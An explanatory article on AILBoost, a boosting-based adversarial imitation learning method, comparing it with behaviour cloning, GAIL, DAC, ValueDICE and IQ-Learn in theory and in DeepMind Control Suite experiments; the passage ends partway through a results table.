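# AILBoost: adversarial imitation learning via boosting

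## What problem in imitation learning was AILBoost built to solve?

AILBoost is an algorithm for imitation learning, which means learning to act from recorded demonstrations without a reward. Jonathan Chang, Dhruv Sreenivas, Kianté Brantley and Wen Sun of Cornell University and Yingbing Huang of the University of Illinois introduced it in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting*, a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Earlier methods of its kind either threw old data away, which made them slow, or reused it in a way that changed the quantity they were minimising. AILBoost trains a sequence of policies, keeps them as a weighted mixture, and reuses all the data they collected, giving each policy's data the same weight as the policy.

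In imitation learning, a learner acts in an environment whose state changes in response to its actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner should imitate an expert policy, but it has only a record of states and the actions the expert took in them. In most of the experiments below, the expert is a program that used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to learn to make a simulated body run or walk.

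### Why a cloned policy drifts

The simplest approach is behaviour cloning (BC), which treats the file as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. Given $N$ recorded pairs, BC picks the policy $\pi$ that makes the expert's actions most probable:

$$\min_\pi \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Every state in that sum is one the expert visited, but once the learner acts for itself, its own actions determine which states come next. A small steering error puts a car slightly off the expert's line, where the data has no examples, so the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the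 episode is about $T\epsilon$, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ later steps. An error rate of one in a thousand could mean ten mistakes in a 100-step episode, compared with 0.1 on average if errors were independent. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it.

Later theory finds that long episodes increase the error less in some settings and much more in others. When states and actions are discrete, changing only the loss function may remove the effect of episode length, according to the summary of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). With continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the controlled system is stable. Expert data with good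 coverage avoids this exponential growth. AILBoost was tested only on continuous control tasks.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the learner. This works, but the expert must remain available during training. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) is for cases where the expert is no longer available, but the learner has the expert's recorded demonstrations and can still practise in the environment.

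### GAIL and the price of fresh data

AIL compares whole patterns of behaviour, where BC compares single decisions. The pattern is the policy's state-action distribution, which measures how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a \mid \pi)$$

Because $d^\pi$ includes the states the learner reaches, it differs from the expert's distribution when the learner drifts off the expert's path. Each such distribution also belongs to exactly one policy that chooses actions from the current state alone, so if a learner with this type of policy matches the expert's distribution, it has recovered the expert's policy.

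Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this into a practical algorithm, GAIL. They borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data. The learner's policy takes the producer's part. The other network, the discriminator $D$, scores each state-action pair between 0 and 1, with high scores for pairs that look like the learner's and low scores for pairs that look like the expert's. Writing $d^e$ for the expert's distribution, the objective is

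$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^e}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates the new recordings from the expert's file more sharply.
3. Use the discriminator's output as a cost, and improve the policy against it with one step of reinforcement learning.

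For a fixed policy, the optimal discriminator is $D = d^\pi/(d^\pi + d^e)$. $D$ is above one half for state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert does, and the policy is penalized for visiting them. The penalty is smaller for pairs the learner visits too rarely. When the two distributions match, $D$ is one half everywhere, so the policy can't lower its penalty by changing which pairs it visits.

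GAIL needs very few demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, GAIL scored 4,516 and BC scored −494 with four trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, while the expert scored 4,463. That gap somewhat overstates GAIL's advantage over BC, because the trajectories kept only some of the steps in each recording, which makes the task harder. The later DAC paper reports that BC is competitive with GAIL on complete trajectories. On Reacher, an arm that moves to a target, BC beat GAIL with four trajectories.

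GAIL does need a lot of interaction with the environment. The first expectation in its objective is an average over $d^\pi$, which changes whenever the policy does. Data from an earlier policy follows that policy's distribution, so GAIL discards it and collects new data. This makes GAIL an on-policy method, whereas off-policy methods also learn from earlier policies' data. Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million pairs in total, on each of HalfCheetah and three similar tasks, and used 75 million pairs on a simulated humanoid. They reported that this was about as much interaction as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. A physical robot that acts twenty times a second would need about two weeks of uninterrupted motion to take 25 million steps.

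### DAC: reuse everything, weight nothing

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) set out to reduce the amount of environment interaction required. They wrote that GAIL needs up to 25 million steps, or roughly 10 million with a newer on-policy training algorithm. Their method, DAC, cut the interaction by an average factor of 10.

DAC keeps every interaction in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and draws on it twice. The policy learns from it through TD3, an off-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm. This use is fairly harmless, because TD3 can learn from other policies' actions and DAC recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator each time it takes a pair from the store. The discriminator also trains on the buffer, and here the objective changes. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the buffer, it becomes

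$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{R}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^e}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

(The randomness bonus does not depend on $D$ and drops out.) An exact correction exists. Importance weighting multiplies each stored pair by how much more, or less, often the current policy would visit it than the buffer contains it:

$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{R}}[w(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{d^e}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

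The weight $w$ is the pair's density under the current policy divided by its density in the buffer. With this weight, the objective equals GAIL's in expectation. Kostrikov and colleagues wrote down the weighted objective but left out the weights, because the two densities are hard to estimate and their ratio can make the discriminator's updates very noisy. They reported that the algorithm worked well without the weights.

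The omission matters because the buffer mixes data from every policy so far. Suppose ten policies have contributed equally, and the expert and the current policy each spend 10 percent of their time on some state-action pair, but the other nine policies never visited it. The pair then makes up 1 percent of the buffer. A discriminator trained on the buffer learns that the pair is ten times as common in the expert's data as in the learner's, so the reward pushes the current policy to visit it more, even though the policy already matches the expert at that pair. To bring the average of all ten up to 10 percent, the current policy would have to spend all its time there. DAC therefore compares the expert with an average of all the policies so far, but returns only the latest one.

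The size of this distortion depends on how fast the policies change. If the last several hundred are nearly identical, their average is close to the current policy and the distortion is small, which is probably why DAC does well in practice. The DAC paper also fixed a separate flaw that had inflated some earlier results. One common form of the GAIL reward is always positive, so it rewards the learner simply for staying alive. On Hopper, where a one-legged jumper scores by not falling over, a learner trained with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything reached about a third of the expert's score. DAC removes this bias by also learning a reward for the end of the episode.

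Chang and colleagues call the mismatch between buffer and policy "a fundamental problem of DAC" and say that DAC's reuse of data "does not guarantee successful imitation". Two of DAC's authors had already given this warning a year after DAC, in the paper that introduced ValueDICE.

### ValueDICE: remove the learner's data from the objective

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, looked for an objective that measures the right divergence and needs no samples from the current policy at all. They started from the reverse KL divergence, the learner's average log ratio of its own state-action distribution to the expert's, which is zero only when the two agree. A standard identity rewrites it as an optimisation over an arbitrary function $x$:

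$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^e) = \min_x \; \log \mathbb{E}_{d^e}\!\left[e^{x(s,a)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x(s,a)]$$

The last term is still an average over the learner's distribution. To get rid of it, ValueDICE writes $x$ as the difference between the value of another function $\nu$ now and its discounted expected value one step later:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[\nu(s',a')]$$

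Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the learner's policy would take there. Summed along an episode, these differences cancel. The $\gamma\nu$ subtracted at the first step comes back at the second, and so on down the line, until only the starting point survives:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \log \mathbb{E}_{d^e}\!\left[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$$

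ValueDICE now needs only the expert's file and a list of starting states. The function $\nu$ also serves as the value function that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would otherwise have to learn separately, so ValueDICE needs no such algorithm.

In theory, this fully solves DAC's problem, but it is hard to estimate from data. It involves the logarithm of an expectation, and in practice the average of a small batch replaces that expectation. The resulting estimate of the logarithm is too low on average. For example, if the quantity is 1 or 9 with equal probability, the logarithm of its mean is 1.61, but batches of one give 0 or 2.20, which average 1.10. Larger batches reduce the error but don't remove it.

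Randomness in the environment causes another bias. The exponent contains an average over possible next states, but a demonstration records only the one that occurred. Exponentiating an estimate based on that single state gives the wrong answer on average unless the environment is deterministic, which GAIL does not require.

Kostrikov and colleagues knew about both biases. They found that correcting for the logarithm made a negligible difference, and that one recorded next state was good enough on their benchmarks. But the MuJoCo simulator they used has deterministic transitions, as does the DeepMind Control Suite, on which Chang and colleagues later compared AILBoost with ValueDICE. We therefore can't learn much from either set of tests about how ValueDICE performs when transitions are random.

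Designers of rival methods raised other objections to ValueDICE. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) argue that it alters the matching problem by mixing some buffer data into its objective when demonstrations are scarce. The original paper defends this on the grounds that the same 10 percent of buffer data goes into both sides of the comparison, so a perfect match remains the optimum. I see no contradiction, because the optimum is unchanged for a learner that can reach it, while a learner that cannot may settle on a different compromise. A result in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) is more worrying in practice. ValueDICE's success on HalfCheetah varied with which algorithm had produced the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

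### Can unweighted reuse be safe after all?

Chang and colleagues were right that DAC came without a guarantee, but a method that reuses old data without correction can still have one. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues proved this in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, first posted in May 2024, too late for Chang and colleagues to take into account. The algorithm they study makes $K$ rounds of updates and fits its reward to data from the $N$ most recent policies, all with equal weight and no importance correction. They prove that it converges as long as $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ (written $o(\sqrt{K})$), meaning that the gap between expert and learner, averaged over all the rounds and measured under the least favourable reward, shrinks to zero as $K$ grows.

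The proof requires the policy to change slowly. Each update penalizes moving away from the previous policy, with the penalty set so that consecutive policies differ by on the order of $1/\sqrt{K}$. A policy from $N$ rounds ago then differs from the current one by at most about $N/\sqrt{K}$, which goes to zero under the condition on $N$. Over 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{K}$ is 100, so the theorem applies to windows of roughly 1% of the history, and this share shrinks as training continues.

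Within that limit, reuse involves a trade. A longer window gives the reward update more data and so a less noisy estimate, but the data are staler. For a fixed window, Chen and colleagues' bound is lowest when $N$ is on the order of

$$\left(\frac{S}{HAB}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $B$ the number of new trajectories per round. Large state spaces favour more reuse, and long episodes favour less.

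They tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, where the learner had to cross an empty square room from one corner to the opposite one, given four hand-made demonstrations. With data from the last 32 policies, the learner matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions in every room. The on-policy version needed all 10,000 interactions of the run to match the expert in the smallest room, which was three squares by three, and had not done so by the end of the run in the two larger rooms. With data from only the last four policies, the learner took longer as the rooms grew, as the formula predicts. Using more than 32 policies helped little.

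The theorem's conditions differ greatly from DAC's setting. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions (an appendix extends it to environments with a particular linear structure), small penalised policy steps and an unlimited supply of expert trajectories. DAC trains neural networks on continuous tasks, puts no such penalty on its policy steps and draws on the whole buffer. Chen and colleagues also ran a neural-network version on three MuJoCo tasks, which they say their theory does not cover. Every window longer than one policy beat the on-policy version there, but they could not identify a pattern in which window worked best. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) brought AIL theory closer to practice by extending it beyond the tabular and linear cases that had dominated it. But Li,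 Zhou and Zhang still wrote in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (ICLR 2026) that the benefits of interacting with the environment "remain poorly understood".

The criticism of DAC therefore applies to DAC as published, but not to all unweighted reuse. Chen and colleagues observe that reusing the entire history, as DAC does, works in practice, but they cannot yet prove that it does. They weight the old policies equally for simplicity and conjecture that carefully designed weights would do better. AILBoost, which was published earlier, keeps the entire history and gives older policies less weight.

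## How does AILBoost work, and what does its theory guarantee?

AILBoost takes its weights from boosting, which combines many weak learners (simple predictors that may each be poor) into one strong predictor. Suppose a first rule predicts house prices from floor area alone. A second rule learns to predict the first rule's errors, and boosting adds a small multiple of its output to the first rule's prediction. A third rule learns the errors that remain, and so on. *Boost Like a (Var)Pro* (2026) describes this as gradient descent on a function, where each weak learner is a direction that improves the combined prediction and its multiplier is the step size. *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2011) explains that the direction is usually not the steepest one, because boosting can choose only among the directions available from its weak learners.

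In AILBoost the weak learners are policies. The ensemble draws policy $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so its state-action distribution is the weighted average

$$\bar d = \sum_i \alpha_i\, d^{\pi_i}$$

AILBoost minimises the reverse KL divergence from this average to the expert's distribution. Because the weights must add up to 1, adding a new policy reduces the older policies' weights.

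### One round of training

Training starts with a single policy of weight 1. Round $t$ then has four steps:

1. Run the newest policy, $\pi_t$, and store its state-action pairs as a separate dataset $\mathcal{D}_t$.
2. Train the discriminator $g$ on the expert's data $\mathcal{D}^e$ and on every dataset so far, giving each dataset the weight of its policy:

$$\max_g \; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_i\, \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[g(s,a)] \;-\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\mathcal{D}^e}\!\left[e^{g(s,a)}\right]$$

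3. Train the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, with SAC (Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm), using $-g$ as the reward.
4. Give $\pi_{t+1}$ the weight $\alpha$, and multiply all the older weights by $1-\alpha$.

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over a dataset. After step 4, the ensemble's distribution is $(1-\alpha)\bar d_t + \alpha\, d^{\pi_{t+1}}$.

In the tests where the learner observes the simulated body's state directly, Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and trained 100 policies. In each round they collected 1,000 state-action pairs, updated the discriminator 100 times and trained the policy for 1,000 steps. At the end, the newest policy has 5% of the weight, the newest 14 together have about half, and the first has 0.6%. They suggest keeping only the latest few policies if memory runs short, because the weight of very old ones is exponentially small.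 At $\alpha = 0.05$ that would change the ensemble considerably, because the latest five policies hold only 23% of the weight and it takes the latest 59 to reach 95%.

### Why the discriminator's output works as a reward

With unlimited data, a single state-action pair contributes $\bar d\,g - d^e e^{g}$ to the discriminator's objective. The derivative with respect to $g$ is zero when $\bar d = d^e e^{g}$, so the best discriminator and the resulting reward are

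$$\hat g(s,a) = \ln\frac{\bar d(s,a)}{d^e(s,a)}, \qquad -\hat g(s,a) = \ln\frac{d^e(s,a)}{\bar d(s,a)}$$

The reward is positive for state-action pairs that the ensemble visits less often than the expert does and negative for those it visits more often, so the new policy learns to favour the pairs that the ensemble visits too rarely. The reward is also the direction of steepest descent on the reverse KL, up to a constant. The slope of the reverse KL with respect to $\bar d(s,a)$ is $\ln(\bar d/d^e)+1$, and adding the same constant everywhere doesn't change which policy is best. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ times the reward, so it finds the policy whose distribution is best aligned with that direction.

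Both terms of the discriminator's objective are plain averages, so for any fixed $g$ a small batch gives an unbiased estimate even when the environment is random. This is not true of ValueDICE. The maximum over $g$ is harder to estimate from a limited number of demonstrations. If a state-action pair occurs in the learner's data but not in the expert's, raising $g$ at that pair always improves the objective, which therefore has no finite maximum. In continuous tasks, this applies to almost every pair in the learner's data. Like DAC, AILBoost penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output. This penalty and the network's limited flexibility keep $g$ finite, so the reward in practice is a smoothed version of the log ratio.

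### An example with two actions

Take an environment with one state and two actions, where the expert picks the first action 70% of the time. AILBoost starts from a policy that picks each action half the time, with $\alpha = 0.2$, and solves every step exactly:

| Policies in ensemble | Share of first action | Reward, first action | Reward, second action | Next policy always takes | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
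| 1 | 0.5 | 0.336 | −0.511 | first | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.154 | −0.288 | first | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.029 | −0.065 | first | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.744 | −0.061 | 0.159 | second | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.595 | 0.162 | −0.300 | first | 0.025 |

Each policy after the first imitates the expert poorly on its own. Always taking the first action gives a reverse KL of 0.357, and always taking the second gives 1.204. But the mixture comes within 0.001 of a perfect match after two additions.

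The ensemble then overshoots. At a share of 0.68, a weight of only 0.0625 on the next policy would bring the share to 0.7, but the policy gets 0.2. After that, the share keeps moving between 0.56 and 0.76. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the ensemble takes ten rounds to pass 0.7, compared with three for $\alpha = 0.2$, but it then stays between 0.665 and 0.715, where the reverse KL is at most 0.003.

An imitation algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 avoids this overshoot. Like AILBoost, it builds a mixture of policies, but it calculates the best weight for each policy as it enters. In the example, a first weight of 0.4 would have reached 0.7 at once. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) analyses this algorithm. Abbeel and Ng could calculate the weight with a short formula because they matched the averages of a few known features. For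 reverse KL, the calculation depends on how the divergence changes along the whole step, but AILBoost's discriminator estimates the log ratio only at the current ensemble.

Zahavy and colleagues showed that, with a slight modification, the 2004 algorithm is a case of Frank-Wolfe, a 1956 optimisation method that repeatedly finds the allowed point that best fits the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. They also added "away steps", which reduce the weight of particular earlier policies that now hinder progress. AILBoost instead shrinks every older policy's weight by the same factor.

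### How the implementation differs

AILBoost trains each new policy with SAC, starting from $\pi_t$ rather than from scratch. As in DAC's policy training, SAC samples uniformly from a buffer of all past experience and recomputes the rewards. Reusing old data this way is fairly harmless.

The warm start probably changes more. After 1,000 further training steps, $\pi_{t+1}$ is likely to be a modest revision of $\pi_t$ and may be far from the best policy for the new reward. This makes large swings like those in the table less likely, but it also means the new policy may not point in the direction the theory requires.

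SAC also adds a bonus for randomness, which the theory leaves out. In the two-action example, a bonus with weight 1 stops the oscillation, but the ensemble settles at a share of 0.604, where the reverse KL is 0.021. A smaller bonus brings the share closer to 0.7.

### The convergence theorem

Chang and colleagues write that this kind of procedure is guaranteed to minimise a smooth objective, citing *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) for the proof. That paper addresses a different problem, in which a learner without any reward should visit all states as evenly as possible. But its algorithm also computes the gradient at the current mixture, trains a policy with that gradient as the reward, and adds the policy to the mixture with a fixed weight.

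Let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between the ensemble and the best achievable value of the objective after $t$ rounds. They prove that

$$\Delta_T \;\le\; (1-\alpha)^T\Delta_0 \;+\; 2\beta\varepsilon_0 \;+\; \varepsilon_1 \;+\; \alpha\beta$$

The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the ensemble changes. The term $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the estimate of the ensemble's distribution, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the furthest a trained policy can fall short of the best policy for its reward.

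The proof follows one round at a time. If there are no errors, a new policy closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, but the gradient changes along the way, which costs up to $\alpha^2\beta$:

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha)\Delta_t + \alpha^2\beta$$

Once the gap is down to $\alpha\beta$, the guaranteed gain and the possible loss cancel. Only a smaller $\alpha$ lowers this floor, no matter how many rounds the algorithm runs.

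With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 rounds, $(1-\alpha)^T$ is 0.006, so less than 1% of the initial gap remains. But for reverse KL, the floor of $0.05\beta$ is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The second derivative of the reverse KL with respect to $\bar d(s,a)$ is $1/\bar d(s,a)$, which grows without limit as the visit probability approaches zero. Chang and colleagues note that their objective is smooth only if the ensemble visits every pair with non-zero probability. With finitely many pairs, that condition makes $\beta$ finite but not necessarily small. Among 1,000 pairs, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, so $\beta$ is at least 1,000 and the floor at least 50. Even in the two-action example, the rarer action's share can fall to about 0.24, which makes $\beta$ about 4 and the floor about 0.8, while the reverse KL started at only 0.087.

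Hazan and colleagues had the same difficulty, because entropy isn't smooth either. They solved this by replacing $\log d$ with $\log(d+\sigma)$ for a small constant $\sigma$, but the guarantee then requires many more rounds. For 1,000 states and a final error of 0.1, their formula requires about 260 million rounds with a mixing weight of $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$. AILBoost does not smooth its objective in this way, and it ran for 100 rounds.

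The error terms are a smaller worry. Chang and colleagues treat the discriminator and each policy as exact solutions in their argument, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this for neural networks. The theorem allows for errors, which don't accumulate across rounds. *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method* (Freund and Grigas, 2013) proves the same for Frank-Wolfe in general. If every subproblem is solved to within $\delta$, the final error contains $\delta$ only about once. But Chang and colleagues did not estimate how large these errors are in AILBoost. The theorem gives a good reason to design the algorithm this way, but it doesn't prove that AILBoost converges to the expert at the settings they used.

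### Can a mixture do what a single policy cannot?

Chang and colleagues give a second argument for the ensemble. They write that a mixture's state-action distribution "can be richer than that from Markovian policies", meaning policies that choose actions from the current state alone, and they cite Hazan and colleagues again. Hazan and colleagues' paper contains a result that contradicts this. Its Lemma 3.3 takes any policy or mixture with distribution $d$ and defines a single random policy

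$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is how often the mixture visits state $s$. The lemma states that $\pi'$ has exactly the same distribution as the mixture. In the two-action example, one policy that takes the first action with probability 0.68 does just what the three-policy ensemble does.

Hazan and colleagues claim only that mixtures of policies can produce a richer set of distributions over whole trajectories than single policies can. Suppose one policy always turns left, another always turns right, and a mixture uses each for half of the episodes. Each episode then contains only left turns or only right turns. A single policy that flips a coin at each step turns left just as often overall, but it mixes left and right turns within an episode. AILBoost's objective does not measure that difference.

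The claim can still hold when the available policies are limited. SAC's usual policy network draws each action from one Gaussian distribution and squashes the result into the allowed range. If half of the ensemble steers well to the left of an obstacle and the other half well to the right, the matching single policy needs an action distribution with two separate peaks, which such a network may be unable to produce. The ensemble is also more practical, because computing $\pi'$ requires knowing how often each policy visits each state, which is hard to estimate in a large environment, while drawing a policy at random requires no estimation. But this is a weaker argument than the paper's, especially since a single SAC policy produced the demonstrations in the state-based tests.

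### Equal weights are also boosting

The AILBoost paper presents proper weighting as the remedy for DAC's unweighted buffer. Simple algebra, which Chang and colleagues do not go through, suggests that the weights themselves aren't the problem. If every policy contributes the same amount of data, the buffer's distribution after $t+1$ policies is

$$\bar d_{t+1} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{t+1}\Big)\bar d_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,d^{\pi_{t+1}}$$

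This is AILBoost's update with $\alpha$ replaced by $1/(t+1)$, so an unweighted buffer is the right training data for an ensemble with equal weights. DAC's mismatch comes from returning the latest policy instead of that ensemble. In the two-action example, the latest policy never scores better than 0.357 after the first round, however good the average is. If DAC kept its policies and drew one at random for each episode, its discriminator would evaluate the same policy that DAC returns.

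Geist, Pérolat and colleagues (2022) make the same connection for Hazan and colleagues' algorithm in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the algorithm is Frank-Wolfe with a constant step, and that a step of $1/(t+1)$ turns it into fictitious play, a classic game theory method in which each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones.

For a smooth objective, the known bounds give little reason to prefer AILBoost's weights. Freund and Grigas bound the error in terms of a constant $C$ that measures the objective's curvature. For 100 rounds, their bound is about $0.028C$ for both a constant weight of 0.05 and equal weights. A step of $2/(t+2)$ gives $0.019C$. Their formula for the best constant weight over 100 rounds gives 0.045, so 0.05 was a sensible choice for a run of that length. In a longer run, the bound keeps falling for equal weights but levels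 off at $0.025C$ for the constant weight.

Geist and colleagues compared the weighting rules on a small grid of four rooms, where they could compute every policy exactly. One task was to match a target distribution of states, using the same log-ratio reward as AILBoost. A constant weight was never better than either shrinking rule. They had expected this because Hazan and colleagues designed the constant weight for approximate solutions. AILBoost's solutions are approximate, and its early policies have had little training. A constant weight phases those policies out faster than equal weighting does, which is plausibly an advantage, though the theorem does not establish it.

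### Convergence results from 2026

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves faster convergence for a version of AIL whose objective penalises large rewards and policies that move away from a reference policy. With $K$ practice episodes and $N$ expert trajectories, the gap in the penalised objective is at most of order $1/K + 1/N$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error takes about twice as much data, whereas worst-case results for ordinary imitation of a stochastic expert require about four times as much. The algorithm returns an equal-weight mixture of all its policies and draws one at the start of each episode.

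In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) had already proved a $1/N$ rate, where $N$ is the number of expert trajectories, for a related method that adds a bonus for randomness. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and measure the KL divergence from the expert to the learner, the opposite direction from AILBoost's.

Neither result covers AILBoost. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm needs bounded rewards and a bonus for exploring uncertain state-action pairs, and AILBoost has neither. They also caution that their rates do not apply directly to the objective without penalties, because the penalties change the solution. SAC's randomness bonus had a similar effect when it moved the two-action ensemble from 0.7 to 0.604.

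## How well did AILBoost perform against earlier methods?

AILBoost's convergence theorem is too weak to be useful at the settings Chang and colleagues chose, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. They tested it in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as walking or catching a ball. For each of five tasks, they trained an expert with reinforcement learning, recorded ten of its episodes, and gave the imitation methods one, five or all ten recordings. Each episode has 500 steps, and a perfect score is 1,000.

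| Task | Difficulty | Numbers in each action | Expert's score | Random policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup Catch | Easy | 2 | 980.8 | 16.4 |
| Walker Walk | Easy | 6 | 966.6 | 19.9 |
| Cheetah Run | Medium | 6 | 910.5 | 0.2 |
| Quadruped Walk | Medium | 12 | 959.2 | 17.9 |
| Humanoid Stand | Hard | 21 | 927.8 | 3.9 |

AILBoost's rivals were BC, DAC, ValueDICE and IQ-Learn. Chang and colleagues put most emphasis on IQ-Learn, because it had beaten many other methods. *IQ-Learn* (2021) does away with the discriminator by learning a single function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. When reinforcement learning includes a bonus for randomness, $Q$ determines both the best policy and the reward for which that policy is best:

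$$\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is the value of state $s$. IQ-Learn adjusts $Q$ so that the implied reward is higher for the expert's behaviour than for the behaviour of the implied policy. With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, so IQ-Learn also trains a policy network to approximate the first formula.

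### From fifteen runs to one score

Each method ran three times on each task with different random seeds, which gives 15 runs per method for each number of demonstrations. To combine the tasks, Chang and colleagues normalised the scores so that the expert's level is 1. The usual formula is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{expert score}-\text{random score}}$$

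A score of 700 on Walker Walk becomes 0.72. The random scores here are so close to zero that leaving them out would hardly change the result.

The paper's averages include the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This keeps a few outlier runs from dominating the result, but it can also hide a method's complete failure on one task, because each task has only three of the 15 runs and the lowest quarter is between three and four runs. The plain mean includes those runs, as does the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of the expert.

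The confidence intervals come from resampling the three runs of each task, so they reflect random variation between training runs but not the choice of these five tasks.

### The lead over DAC and IQ-Learn

AILBoost had the best mean, IQM and optimality gap with one, five and ten demonstrations. Chang and colleagues report that it consistently matched the expert with a single demonstration, and that its lead was larger on harder tasks. IQ-Learn failed completely on Humanoid Stand with one demonstration. They present these results as charts, without a table of final scores.

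A single demonstration contains more data here than in some earlier work. Chang and colleagues don't mention thinning their recordings, so one demonstration contains 500 state-action pairs. The four thinned trajectories in the GAIL experiments contained about 200 pairs in total. But consecutive steps are similar, so 500 pairs from one episode are less informative than 500 from many episodes.

The comparison with DAC is closer than the averages suggest. Chang and colleagues estimated that AILBoost had about a 50% probability of scoring higher than DAC on a randomly chosen task. They point out that this measure ignores the size of each win, and that AILBoost's mean and IQM were significantly higher. Its wins must therefore have been larger than its losses on average. If AILBoost beat DAC in every pairing of runs on Humanoid Stand, for example, an overall figure of 50% would mean it won only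 37.5% of the pairings on the other four tasks.

One bad task would barely lower DAC's IQM, so DAC probably fell well short in some runs on other tasks too. Most likely, DAC did badly in a substantial minority of runs and otherwise equalled or narrowly beat AILBoost. That would make AILBoost more reliable than DAC, but not better on every task, as Chang and colleagues state in one of their captions.

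The published abstract describes AILBoost's performance as "state-of-the-art" with as little as one expert trajectory, while the preprint's abstract calls it "competitive". The preprint's abstract also says that DAC outperforms ValueDICE and IQ-Learn, which is probably a mistake, because the rest of the preprint makes this claim for AILBoost. AILBoost's averages on these five tasks fit "state-of-the-art", but "competitive" better describes its chance of beating DAC.

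IQ-Learn's failure is surprising given its earlier results. On MuJoCo tasks with one demonstration, *IQ-Learn* reports these scores:

| Task | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305.1 | 3,312.1 | 3,546.4 | 3,532.7 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,080.6 | 3,835.6 | 5,076.6 | 5,098.3 |
| Walker | 4,107.9 | 3,842.6 | 5,134.0 | 5,274.5 |

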